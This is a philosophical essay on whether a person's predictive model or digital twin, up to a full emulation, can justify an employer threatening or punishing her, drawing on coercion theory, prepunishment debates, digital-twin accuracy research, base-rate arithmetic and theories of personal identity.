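# Can a predictive model of a person justify threats against that person?

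## The question and the argument behind it

A predictive model of a person takes in information about someone and estimates what that person will do. The simplest are statistical scores, but philosophers have imagined far more detailed ones, up to a working copy of a mind. The moral question is whether someone who runs such a model and objects to what it does may threaten or punish the real person on that basis. Philosophers of punishment have discussed a similar question since 1992, when Christopher New asked whether police who knew that someone would commit a crime tomorrow could reasonably punish that person today. A simulation complicates New's question because something that looks like the offence has already taken place inside it.

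Suppose Ada's firm has laid off its payroll staff, and every Friday, starting this week, each employee will go into the vault alone and take the wages they are owed. On Monday, Ada's employer builds a model of her from her messages, expense claims and work record, and runs it alone in a simulated vault. The model takes its wages and then $500 more. The employer then threatens to punish Ada, who has taken nothing, by dismissing her for theft and entering the reason on her record. Ada is the original, the real person whom the model represents, and her employer is the modeller, the agent who runs the model and makes the threat.

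The case is based on one in Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, in which a company, MegaTech, predicts on Monday which employees would steal from its vault on Friday and immediately fires them. Greene stipulates that the predictions are reliable enough to meet the criminal standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt. MegaTech can show its employees only a prediction, whereas Ada's employer can play her a recording.

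The recording means different things for different kinds of model. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, usually from the behaviour of other people with similar records. It contains no vault or theft. A behavioural model predicts what a particular person will say or do without reproducing the workings of that person's mind. An example is a language model trained on Ada's messages and prompted with a description of the vault. An emulation, which remains hypothetical for human beings, is a copy of a mind detailed enough that it might itself be a thinking, feeling subject. The sentence "The model stole $500" is false of a risk score. For a behavioural model, it is shorthand for an output that depicts Ada stealing. An emulation is the only one of the three in which somebody might literally have decided to steal, and even then no money would have left the real vault.

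### Three things the employer might say

The employer's threat could take at least three forms, and they need very different defences.

The employer might make what this report calls the deterrent threat, "Steal and I will punish you." The punishment depends on what Ada herself does on Friday, and she can avoid it by leaving the $500 where it is. He uses the model only to decide to speak to her. Such threats are common at work. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, takes it that an employer presumably does not wrong an employee by threatening to fire her unless she comes to work on time, and Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" a legitimate proposal. Ada may still resent being singled out, and she may have a fair complaint about how the employer got her messages, but he is not proposing to punish her for anything the model did.

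He might instead say, "I will punish you because your model stole." This is the punitive threat, and Ada can do nothing to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguish two senses of the English word "threat". In the first, a speaker announces harm to come ("you'll pay for that"). In the second, the speaker makes the harm conditional on the listener's conduct in order to influence that conduct ("if you touch that, I'll slug you"). The punitive threat is of the first kind. It is nearly useless for influencing Ada's conduct, because she can avert the harm only by fleeing or resisting. Any defence of it has to rest on the claim that she deserves the punishment, and the model is the only evidence for that.

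The leverage threat is "Do as I say, or I will punish you for what your model did." Suppose the employer demands that Ada work unpaid overtime. The employer must then justify both the punishment and making it conditional on her refusal. Kiener's example of blackmail shows that attaching such a condition can be wrong even when the threatened act is not. Someone who knows of another person's crimes is permitted to report them to the police, but wrongs that person by threatening to report them unless he enrols in a clinical trial. So the leverage threat might wrong Ada even if she really had stolen. The threat also fits poorly with its stated justification. If Ada ought to suffer for the theft in the simulation, a month of overtime doesn't change that, and an employer willing to drop the charge in exchange can hardly be seeking justice.

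The employer may reply that he is not threatening Ada, because he could dismiss her today and is offering her a way out. Philosophers of coercion test such claims by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the course of events that would count as normal without it. A threat leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the standard example, from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick uses the second baseline because it is the one the slave himself would prefer. If the firm regularly dismisses people whose models steal, the employer can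 likewise describe his proposal to Ada as leniency. Whether that description is honest depends on whether he was entitled to dismiss her for the model's theft, so he cannot use it to show that he was.

The employer may also say that he is only warning Ada. Anderson defines a threat as a communication that the speaker will act to harm the listener's interests. A warning reports a danger that would exist without the report. A colleague who tells Ada that the firm dismisses people whose models steal is warning her, and may be doing her a great favour. The employer is announcing what he himself will do, so all three of his statements are threats by Anderson's definition.

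Nozick drew the line a little differently. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, illustrates his test with an employer who says the business will close if the workforce votes for a union. If he has committed himself to closing because he wants to frighten the voters, he is threatening them. If he would prefer to close after such a vote and says so only to inform them, he is warning them. The disputed case is the employer who would close after a vote for the union anyway, but says so to sway the vote. The deterrent threat to Ada may be like that, if the firm dismisses thieves regardless of the policy's effect on others. The leverage threat cannot be, because the employer has chosen the harm for its effect on her decision about the overtime.

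### Punishment, liability and standing

Definitions of punishment usually start from five elements listed by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and quoted in *What is punishment?* (Thomsen 2022). In the standard case, punishment involves pain or other unpleasant consequences, is for an offence against legal rules, falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence, is carried out intentionally by people other than the offender, and is imposed by an authority that the legal system has set up. Hart had courts in mind, but Thomsen points out that people also naturally speak of parents punishing children and bosses punishing negligent employees. A definition that covers Ada's employer has to drop the references to law.

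A definition of punishment also has to include condemnation, which Hart's list leaves out. Joel Feinberg started from that omission in a 1960s essay arguing that punishment expresses condemnation, and *Punishment as Language* traces one variety of this expressive view to his essay. Condemnation separates a punishment from a mere penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) gives the example of a parking ticket, which may deter people or recover costs without suggesting that society condemns them. Combining Hart's and Feinberg's accounts, we can define punishment as hard treatment that carries censure and is imposed for an offence by someone who claims the authority to impose it. By this definition, Ada's employer would be punishing her if he dismissed her for theft and recorded it, but only taking a precaution if he changed the lock on the vault or asked a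 colleague to go in with her.

Some philosophers would object that Ada cannot be punished, because she is innocent. Susan Dimock, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, holds that a penal system can victimise innocent people but cannot punish them. Hart did speak of punishing people who neither are offenders nor are thought to be, but he called such cases sub-standard or secondary. Thomsen considers two cases that resemble Ada's. In one, a schoolmaster canes Pea for breaking the rules, and a year later canes her sister Pod, who has broken none, because she seems to have the same wilful character. Thomsen finds it strange to call Pod's treatment punishment. In the other, the authorities have excellent grounds to expect a citizen to commit a serious offence, and they imprison her for it for many years. Thomsen thinks the word "punished"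 does not sound particularly odd in this case. Ada is like Pod if the model is a separate individual whom she merely resembles, and like the citizen if it is a forecast of her own conduct.

Whether we use the word "punishment" makes little moral difference. Hart used the term "definitional stop" for answering a moral objection by defining the troublesome case away, and Thomsen agrees that the moral issue is the same under either usage. If dismissing Ada for the model's theft is not punishment, it is still very like punishing an innocent person and needs the same defence.

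The defence has to show two separate things about the people involved. A person is liable to punishment when punishing them would not wrong them. Whether someone is liable is a narrower question than whether punishment is a good thing. Hart distinguished the question of why we should have a system of punishment at all from the questions of who may properly be punished and how much. A firm might have excellent reasons to punish thieves, and Ada could accept them all and still deny that she is a thief.

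Standing is the entitlement of a particular agent to blame, threaten or punish a particular person. Thomsen describes a mob that drags a convicted offender from jail before sentencing and hangs her. Even if she was liable to severe punishment, the mob was not entitled to inflict it. Aquinas reserved coercive power for the whole people or a public official, and allowed the head of a household to impose only lesser punishments. In modern criminal law an offender must answer to the political community as a whole through its courts, while in a civil case the injured person decides whether to seek redress. An employer has some authority over his employees' conduct at work, but whether that authority extends to what happens in a simulation he built himself is a further question.

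### The argument in premises

There are two ways to get from the model's theft to Ada's liability. The direct route treats the theft as hers already:

- (1) The model did X.
- (2) What the model did, the original did.
- (3) Whoever did X is liable to punishment for it.

The predictive route treats the theft as evidence about her:

- (1) The model did X.
- (2\*) So the original will do X, or would do X in those conditions.
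- (3\*) Whoever will do X, or would do X, is liable to punishment for it.

Either route ends with the conclusion that Ada is liable. To reach a justified threat the employer needs two more premises:

- (4) If a person is liable to a punishment, it is permissible to threaten that person with it.
- (5) This modeller has the standing to make the threat and to carry it out.

On the direct route, premise (3) is close to common sense, although abolitionists, who hold that legal punishment cannot be justified, would reject it as a claim about criminal law. Premise (2) needs more defence. In an ordinary theft case, the matching claim is that the woman on trial is the woman who was in the vault, and fingerprints can settle it. That inquiry assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) states, that someone is responsible for a past action only if he or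 she is identical to the person who performed it. John Locke had the same idea when he called "person" a forensic term, one that assigns actions and their merit. Fingerprints could not show that Ada and her model, which exist at the same time in different places, are one agent, so the employer needs a theory of personal identity on which they are.

The predictive route does not need any such theory. Ada and the model can be distinct, provided the model is accurate. The argument then depends partly on (2\*), which is a matter of evidence, and more heavily on (3\*), which would allow prepunishment, punishment for a predicted offence before the person commits it. The "will" and the "would" in these premises are also not equivalent. When MegaTech fires an employee on Monday, the employee never reaches the vault on Friday, so it is no longer true that he will steal. On Greene's description of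 the case, it is true only that he would have stolen if the company had not stepped in. Ada's dismissal would have the same effect, and her employer would then be punishing her for a theft he had prevented.

The two routes are easy to confuse. An employer who tells Ada "you stole" may switch to "well, you would have" when questioned, then return to the first claim when she asks what she has actually done. But support for one claim need not support the other. Better predictions strengthen (2\*) but not (2), since a forecaster can be right about Ada every time without being Ada.

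Premise (4) is not quite true as it stands, because it is sometimes wrong to threaten to do something that one may permissibly do, as in blackmail. Anderson examines a principle that runs in the opposite direction, that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to threaten to do it. Even if that principle is true, premise (4) does not follow from it. The premise is plausible for the deterrent threat but doubtful for the leverage threat.

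Anderson goes further and denies that the wrongness of the threatened act explains the wrongness of the threat. Threatening to pick someone's pocket is feeble and rather puzzling, because the victim can simply guard the pocket, while threatening to beat someone up is a serious wrong. On his account, a credible threat uses the speaker's power over the listener to close off options the listener would otherwise have. So if Ada's employer is bluffing, he has still used his power over her job to narrow what she can do. That may wrong her, even if he protests afterwards that he never meant to dismiss her and so never meant to do her any wrong.

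### A reason to threaten and a right to threaten

"Justify" has a strategic sense as well as a moral one, and the premises concern only the moral sense. A threat is strategically justified when making it serves the threatener's ends. For the leverage threat the calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that Ada gives in, *B* the value to the employer of what he demands, and *C* what it would cost him to carry out the threat if she refuses. Leaving aside any effect on his reputation or on other employees, the threat pays on average when

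*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If the overtime is worth $1,000 to him and replacing Ada would cost $2,000, he can expect to gain from the threat if she is more than two-thirds likely to comply. Her guilt and the model's accuracy can affect this result only by changing *p*, the probability that she complies. For instance, she may be more easily frightened by a recording she finds lifelike. A robber with a gun could use the same formula to decide whether to threaten someone.

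The two senses remain distinct even for consequentialists, who judge acts and practices by their results. They hold that a good enough outcome is a moral justification, but they count Ada's losses as well as her employer's gains. They would also ask whether a less burdensome measure, such as a second person in the vault, would protect the money equally well. The employer's profit gives him a motive, but it doesn't settle whether he would be wronging Ada.

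## What a model can show about the person it models

In premise (2\*), the employer infers from what the model did what Ada will do, or would do in the same conditions. The model may well sound like her, since he built it from her messages and work record. But to support the premise, it has to be right about Ada in particular, on a matter where she may differ from most of her colleagues. Researchers have tested behavioural models of individuals on thousands of people, but the main tests use survey questions and small experiments, and none involves a theft.

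### Building and scoring a model of one person

Researchers often call a behavioural model of one person a digital twin. They usually build one by putting the person's interview transcript or past answers into a general language model's prompt and instructing the model to reply as that person would. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on people's recorded answers or choices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation" and sets the goal of being close enough to be useful. That goal is sensible for market research, but a firm that wants to dismiss someone for theft needs more than a useful approximation.

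The best-known early experiment is reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An automated interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to imitate that person. The people and their models answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The models chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27.03% for random guessing.

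When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency to get a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85. This is the source of the often-quoted claim that the models were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. The models' raw accuracy was 69%, but the claim is easy to misread as meaning that they were right 85% of the time.

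Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, produced a public dataset for the same purpose. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers built twins from most of the answers and held back 88 questions, mainly on judgement and purchasing, to test them. For questions with a numerical answer, they scored each prediction as

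accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of possible answers).

If Ada answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for people who answered the same questions again weeks later. Random answers still scored 59.17%, because this measure gives partial credit for near misses.

### Averages and individuals

A model can score well on these measures while containing very little information about the individual. If most people answer a question similarly, a model that always gives the typical answer will usually be close.

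Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much the personal information added. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and compared their answers with their twins' answers. Twins with the full personal record scored 74.8%. Twins with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, scored 74.6%, and the same language model with no personal information scored 73.4%.

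The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly, apart from any consistent shift or stretch in the scale, and 0 would mean they captured none. The average was about 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographics alone, so the extra information helped only slightly to tell people apart.

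Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared language models with an even simpler method, which predicts that each person will answer a question with the average of the other participants' answers. This method uses no information about the person whose answer it predicts, yet it beat the language models in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Language model | Average answer for everyone |
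|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Collection of 210 social science experiments | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and the scoring methods differ between rows. The rule has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which most of the models had not seen. Even so, a good overall score doesn't show that a model accurately models any particular person.

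Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person departed from the average answer. The models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these departures. Some of that variation is unpredictable noise, but about 61% of it persisted when participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, so most of what the model missed was a stable fact about the person. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions; for example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. If that pattern holds for conduct, the employer would learn more from how Ada behaved the last time she was alone with the firm's money than from everything she has written about other subjects.

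Ada's employer works largely from her messages, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines a similar method, predicting personality scores from people's writing. Many of the models tested gave predictions close to those they would have made for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Newer methods do better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that searches a person's past answers for those relevant to each new question. In one comparison, it raised the share of exactly correct predictions on Twin-2K-500 from about 57% to 62%. In a later revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both interviews and survey answers. Its predictions agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time, so they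 clearly reflected something specific to the person. It also predicted people's scores on five personality traits with an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65 from giving everyone the average score. A model can now be informative about one person's attitudes and self-described traits.

### From survey answers to theft

In the same revision, the simulations were much less successful at predicting what people do with money. The participants had played five economic games with real payments, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given both interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The two-hour interview didn't help, even though there was room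 for improvement, since the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. These games are very different from stealing $500, but they are closer to it than a question about religion is.

Language models also tend to give respectable answers. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched their originals less well on questions that made people want to look good. In the Twin-2K-500 tests, about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the twins. A model with this bias might wrongly predict honesty more often than it wrongly predicts theft. A simulated theft would then be better evidence than the model's average accuracy suggests. But a prompt about an unguarded vault may read like the start of a crime story, and the model may continue it as one.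 The employer would have to test his own model on real cases to find out which tendency is stronger.

Studies of reoffending come closer to serious wrongdoing, but their results conflict. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that a language model's predictions of which defendants would reoffend added nothing to the information already in the trial's records, which was not very predictive. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) finds that written exchanges between residents of low-security correctional facilities strongly predicted reoffending. The second result is some encouragement to the employer, who is also working from what someone wrote. But everyone in that study had already been convicted, and reconviction is common (18% to 55%, depending on the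 country), whereas Ada's employer is trying to predict something that very few payroll clerks do.

### What one simulated theft is worth

If the model steals, the chance that the employee would steal too depends on how common theft is among employees. Suppose that 1 in 100 employees would steal if left alone in the vault, and that the model steals in 85% of the cases where the employee would and doesn't steal in 85% of the cases where the employee wouldn't.

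In a workforce of 10,000, there would be 100 potential thieves, and the model would correctly identify 85 of them. It would also wrongly show 15% of the 9,900 honest employees stealing, which is 1,485 people. Of the 1,570 employees whose models steal, only 85 would steal themselves, or about 5%. In general, if *b* is the proportion of people who would steal and *a* is the model's accuracy either way, the chance that someone whose model steals would steal too is

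*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

At 99% accuracy, the chance that a flagged employee is a thief rises to 50%, because the model would correctly identify 99 thieves and wrongly flag 99 honest people. For that chance to reach 95%, the model would have to be right about 99.95% of the time, or wrong about only one employee in 2,000. A model that predicted nobody would steal would also be right about 99% of the firm's employees.

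These results depend heavily on the starting figure, which varies with the situation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews experiments in which people could cheat for money. In many, between 40% and 70% of participants were completely honest, but one found almost no cheating. If half the staff would steal, the 85% model would be right about 85% of the people it picked out. The employer therefore needs to know how people behave in a vault like his, with similar sums and a similar chance of getting caught.

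He might object that Ada isn't a random employee, because her record shows money troubles and a grudge against the firm. If so, he can start from a higher figure than 1 in 100. But if the model has already used her record, he would be counting the same evidence twice. Rerunning the simulation has a similar problem. If the model steals in 990 of 1,000 runs, he has learned a lot about the model, but every run relies on the same messages and repeats the same mistakes about her.

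Even a 5% chance that Ada will steal is more than five times the rate among employees generally, and it might justify sending a second person into the vault. But recording her as a thief can't be justified, since about nineteen of every twenty people in her position would be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to police lists of likely offenders. The employer would also find it hard to learn from his mistakes, because once he dismisses Ada on Monday, nobody can find out whether she would have stolen on Friday.

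### Would a better model be enough?

Suppose a future model is so accurate that when it simulates Ada stealing, there is a 95% chance that she would steal. It may still seem wrong to convict her on that basis. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* gives an example in which only Alan or Beatrice could have committed a murder, and men committed 95% of past murders. It seems plainly wrong to convict Alan on that figure alone, yet acceptable to convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time in such situations, even though the chance of error is higher. This puzzle about statistical evidence is called the proof paradox.

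Roy Sorensen's explanation, which Kaiserman discusses, is that a crime must help to cause the verdict. The murder caused what the eyewitness saw, but it did not cause the statistics about men. This condition would rule out any conviction based on Ada's model, because a theft on Friday can't cause a simulation run the Monday before. Kaiserman thinks the condition is too strict. If a killer told a friend the day before that she was going to do it, the friend's testimony is good evidence, even though it was the killer's intention, not the killing, that led her to tell the friend. Similarly, if Ada had written to a friend that she planned to take an extra $500, the plan could have caused both her model's theft and her own. If the model stole because people of her age and income often have debts, her plan would not link the two thefts.

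David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it if it were false. The eyewitness evidence meets this test, at least roughly, because the witness would probably not have named Alan if he were innocent. The statistical evidence does not, because men would have committed 95% of past murders whether or not Alan committed this one.

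Building a model from someone's own words doesn't by itself avoid the proof paradox. The model's behaviour is sensitive evidence only if the model would not have stolen on Monday had Ada not been going to steal on Friday. If she would refrain because she is more scrupulous than the employer supposes, her messages might have been different, and so might the model's behaviour, which makes the evidence sensitive to some degree. But if she would refrain because of a sudden pang of conscience at the vault door, her messages up to Monday would have been the same, and the model would still have stolen.

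The employer can check part of this by replacing Ada's messages with a colleague's and running the model again. If the model still steals, he learns little about Ada from the theft. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check on the new studies by Peng's group by shuffling the predictions among participants. The share of individual variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing, so the twins' predictions did depend slightly on the particular person. But Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer on average to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Much of the output of twins like these would have been the same whoever the original was.

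### Knowing a free act in advance

Sensitivity may be too demanding a test for beliefs about the future. Kaiserman gives the example of knowing that Ellie will check her phone today. If she weren't going to, perhaps because she was about to lose it, he would still have believed that she would. So the belief is not sensitive, but it would be odd to deny that he knows.

He appeals instead to a condition called safety. Someone knows something only if it is true in every close possibility in which they believe it. A possibility is close if it could easily have come about. A driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. He would know it in ordinary countryside, where a fake is a remote possibility.

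The objection from indeterminism is that the past and the laws of nature don't fix free choices in advance. In Kaiserman's example, Algy will break the speed limit tomorrow, and Ben, the sheriff, predicts it. If Algy's choice is undetermined, he could keep to the limit even if everything up to now had been exactly the same. Ben would have the same evidence in either case, so it seems that he can't know what Algy will do.

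Kaiserman replies that a possibility can share our whole past and still be remote. Suppose Algy has sped along the same road every day for twenty years and regards this small act of defiance as part of who he is. He could slow down tomorrow, but that possibility is remote because he would have to act very much out of character. Ben's belief is therefore safe, and he can know that Algy will freely choose to speed. Some philosophers hold that there is no fact yet about what Algy will do. Kaiserman answers that there is then no future offence to punish, so the question of prepunishment does not arise.

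This is a good reply to the claim that free acts are always unknowable, but it doesn't help the employer much. Ada has no twenty-year habit of robbing vaults. If half the people whose models steal are honest, as in the 99% example, the employer could easily have formed the same belief about an honest person, so his belief about Ada looks unsafe even if it is true. He would be in Ben's position if her messages showed that she had taken extra money every payday for years and meant to continue, but then he would hardly need a simulation.

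Kaiserman also accepts that nobody can know a crime will happen while they are still considering whether to prevent it. Ben can still know that Algy will speed, because he has decided not to prevent it. The only ways to stop Algy, such as locking him up for life, would be grossly disproportionate. Ada's employer can easily protect the vault, so while he is still deciding what to do, he can know at most that she would steal, not that she will.

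### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

US federal courts have been considering what to require of a computer's output when no expert witness presents it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if Rule 702 would cover that evidence coming from a witness, but it would exempt "basic scientific instruments."

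The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that on 3–4 June 2026 the Standing Committee, which oversees the evidence committee, decided not to recommend action for now and sent the rule back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), published in late August, reports that the evidence committee plans a small conference on the draft in the fall and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

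Even if the courts adopted Rule 707, it would only affect whether a jury could see the output of a model like Ada's. The jury would still have to decide how much the output proved. The rule also wouldn't bind her employer, who can dismiss her without going to court.

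## Whether the model's acts are the person's acts

The direct route depends on premise (2), that the original did whatever the model did. Locke, who called "person" a forensic term, also proposed a test for whether someone is the same person as an earlier one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the test is whether her consciousness extends back to the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Readers usually take this to mean that she remembers them. On that reading, people are accountable only for what they remember doing. Locke asked how punishing someone for the acts of a self she can't remember being would differ from her "being created miserable."

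By this standard, Ada is innocent of the theft in the simulation. Nothing passed from the simulation to her, so she has no memory of the theft. If her employer plays her the recording, she will see the theft but won't remember committing it. Even implanting the memory wouldn't be enough. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who receives another person's memory of walking in Antarctica wakes up recalling the bitter cold and deep snow, but he doesn't become the person who walked there.

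But Locke's test is too strict to settle the matter, because people can be guilty of things they have forgotten. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, imagined a boy who steals apples. As a young officer, he remembers stealing the apples and captures an enemy flag. As a general, he remembers capturing the flag but not stealing the apples. If memory determines identity, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Modern followers of Locke avoid this contradiction by appealing to psychological continuity, which requires only a chain of overlapping links. These links include intentions, beliefs and character as well as memories, and the later states must depend causally on the earlier ones. So the employer may still argue that such a chain connects Ada to the thief in the computer,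 whatever she remembers.

### A theft needs a thief

Premise (2) attributes the model's act to the original person, so it requires that the model acted. A behavioural model only depicts Ada stealing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss distinguishes thinking from the appearance of thinking. A programmer can make a computer output "I am HAL" without giving it any understanding of the question it is answering. Pruss holds that when Google answers "seven plus five," it only processes characters, "with no responsibility or thought."

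Language models do far more than this, and philosophers disagree about whether one could have a mind. But the employer would gain little if one did, because a model with a mind of its own would be like an actor playing Ada, and an actor who plays a thief doesn't make anyone guilty of theft. The model also has the wrong kind of causal connection to Ada's past. Ada remembers her first day at the firm because she lived through it, while the model's account of that day comes from what she typed about it afterwards.

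The direct route therefore needs an emulation, and Pruss would rule that out too. He argues that there is always an objective answer to how many persons are present, whereas the number of intelligent programs may be a matter of convention. In one of his examples, ten computers run the same intelligent program while an eleventh corrects any that strays from the others. He thinks there is a good case for counting ten intelligent programs and also for counting one. If he is right that no computer could be a person, the direct route fails for every kind of model. But he sets aside split-brain patients, who raise doubts about whether even human persons are always easy to count. To give the employer his best chance, we can assume that an emulation of Ada would be a person.

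### Three thefts and one scan

Ada takes $50 from the petty cash. At noon the following Monday, the employer scans her brain without harming her and starts the emulation at once. That afternoon, the emulation uses its access to the firm's bank account to transfer $500 of real money to an account of its own. On Friday, Ada takes $500 from the vault. Premise (2) is true only if Ada is answerable for the emulation's transfer on Monday.

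On bodily theories of identity, Ada is plainly not the emulation. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that we appear to be animals, and that nobody can move an animal into a computer by copying information from its brain. The organism stays behind, whether or not the scan harms it. Nobody could truly say of a computer that it was once a microscopic embryo. On this view, the emulation is at most a new person who seems to remember Ada's life, so Ada answers for the petty cash and the vault, but only the emulation answers for the transfer.

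The bodily view has more trouble with acts committed before the copying. Suppose a criminal's cerebrum is transplanted into another body, and the person who wakes up remembers the crime and looks forward to getting away with it. If he is a different person from the criminal, and responsibility requires identity, he deserves no blame, which the encyclopedia calls hard to believe. Olson has suggested that responsibility may follow psychological continuity even though identity does not. If so, the emulation could share the blame for the petty cash without being Ada.

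Psychological theories have the opposite problem, since they seem to make Ada two people. After noon, both the woman in the scanner and the emulation are psychologically continuous with the Ada of that morning. If both were that Ada, they would be the same person as each other, which they aren't. Many philosophers therefore add a no-branching clause, under which continuity preserves identity only if it leads to a single successor.

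Taken strictly, this clause implies that the scan ended Ada's existence. Olson finds that hard to take seriously, because Martians could be scanning his brain as he writes, and he would then cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing. The clause would also let criminals escape responsibility. If Ada ceased to exist at noon, nobody is left to answer for the petty cash. Sandberg (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, recalls a comic story in which an amoeba-like alien, guilty of selling indecent pictures to biologists, escaped punishment by dividing, after which both halves claimed to be innocent and under age.

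A defender could say that Ada survives because she keeps her body, and the emulation is someone new. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but he doubts that psychological theorists are entitled to say it. They hold that a person could survive a scan that destroyed her body, so they need to explain why having the same body starts to matter when there are two candidates. Whatever they answer, the no-branching clause doesn't help the employer with Monday's transfer, because it implies that Ada and the emulation are different people.

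### Guilt that follows the branches

Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from branching. In his example, a surgeon transplants one half of a man's brain into each of his two brothers, and both survivors wake up with the man's memories, intentions and character. Parfit thought that the man can't be identical to both and that nothing could make him identical to only one, but that the outcome is about as good for him as ordinary survival. He concluded that psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than identity, are what matter in survival.

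He was officially neutral on whether practices we used to base on identity should now rest on these psychological relations. If responsibility does rest on them, Ada and the emulation are both answerable for the petty cash. Each inherits the plan to take it, the memory of taking it and the character that led to the theft. Connectedness fades over a lifetime, which may affect what someone deserves, but very little would fade in a week.

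The employer could use this theory to argue that Ada is guilty of the emulation's transfer. The encyclopedia notes that psychological continuity might hold between people who exist at the same time. On Monday afternoon, Ada and the emulation share nearly all their memories, and a chain of continuity runs from the emulation back to Ada that morning, then forward to Ada at her desk. If any such chain is enough, the emulation's guilt for the transfer can also be Ada's.

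But the direction of the chain matters. A thief decides to steal, takes the money and later remembers taking it, so the connections that support blame run forward from the act. The emulation's decision affected its own later memories and desires, but not Ada's. If direction didn't matter, Ada would have become guilty on Monday afternoon while she was processing invoices. Blame for an act should pass only to people whose minds developed from the mind that performed it. Both successors meet this condition for the petty cash, but only the emulation meets it for the transfer, and only Ada meets it for the vault.

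David Lewis's theory gives the same answers while keeping identity. Lewis held that when one person appears to divide, there were two people all along, sharing a single body until the division. The encyclopedia compares them to two roads that run together for a stretch and then separate. On this account, usually called multiple occupancy, two people took the petty cash, and they have led separate lives since noon on Monday. An odd consequence is that the number of people who took the cash depends on how many copies are made later. If the employer makes a thousand emulations next month, then a thousand more people took it, although nobody in the office could have known.

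*Asymmetric Personal Identity* allows a similar view without the extra people. It describes a man called Mitty who lives a dull suburban life by day, unaware that he fights crime by night. The paper proposes that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. If the same is true of Ada and her emulation, the emulation can truly say "I took the petty cash," while Ada could have truly said on Monday morning "I will not transfer the $500." This one-way relation describes responsibility after copying well, though "identity" may seem the wrong name for it.

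Even if copies share guilt for the past, it is unclear how much punishment is due. Sandberg proposed dividing a person's possessions fairly among the copies but punishing all of them for crimes in their shared past. The employer lost $50 only once, so it can't demand the full sum from both Ada and the emulation. Blame is harder to divide because neither of them committed only half of the theft. If the employer punished one and considered the matter settled, that one could complain that the other had escaped.

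### Walker's types

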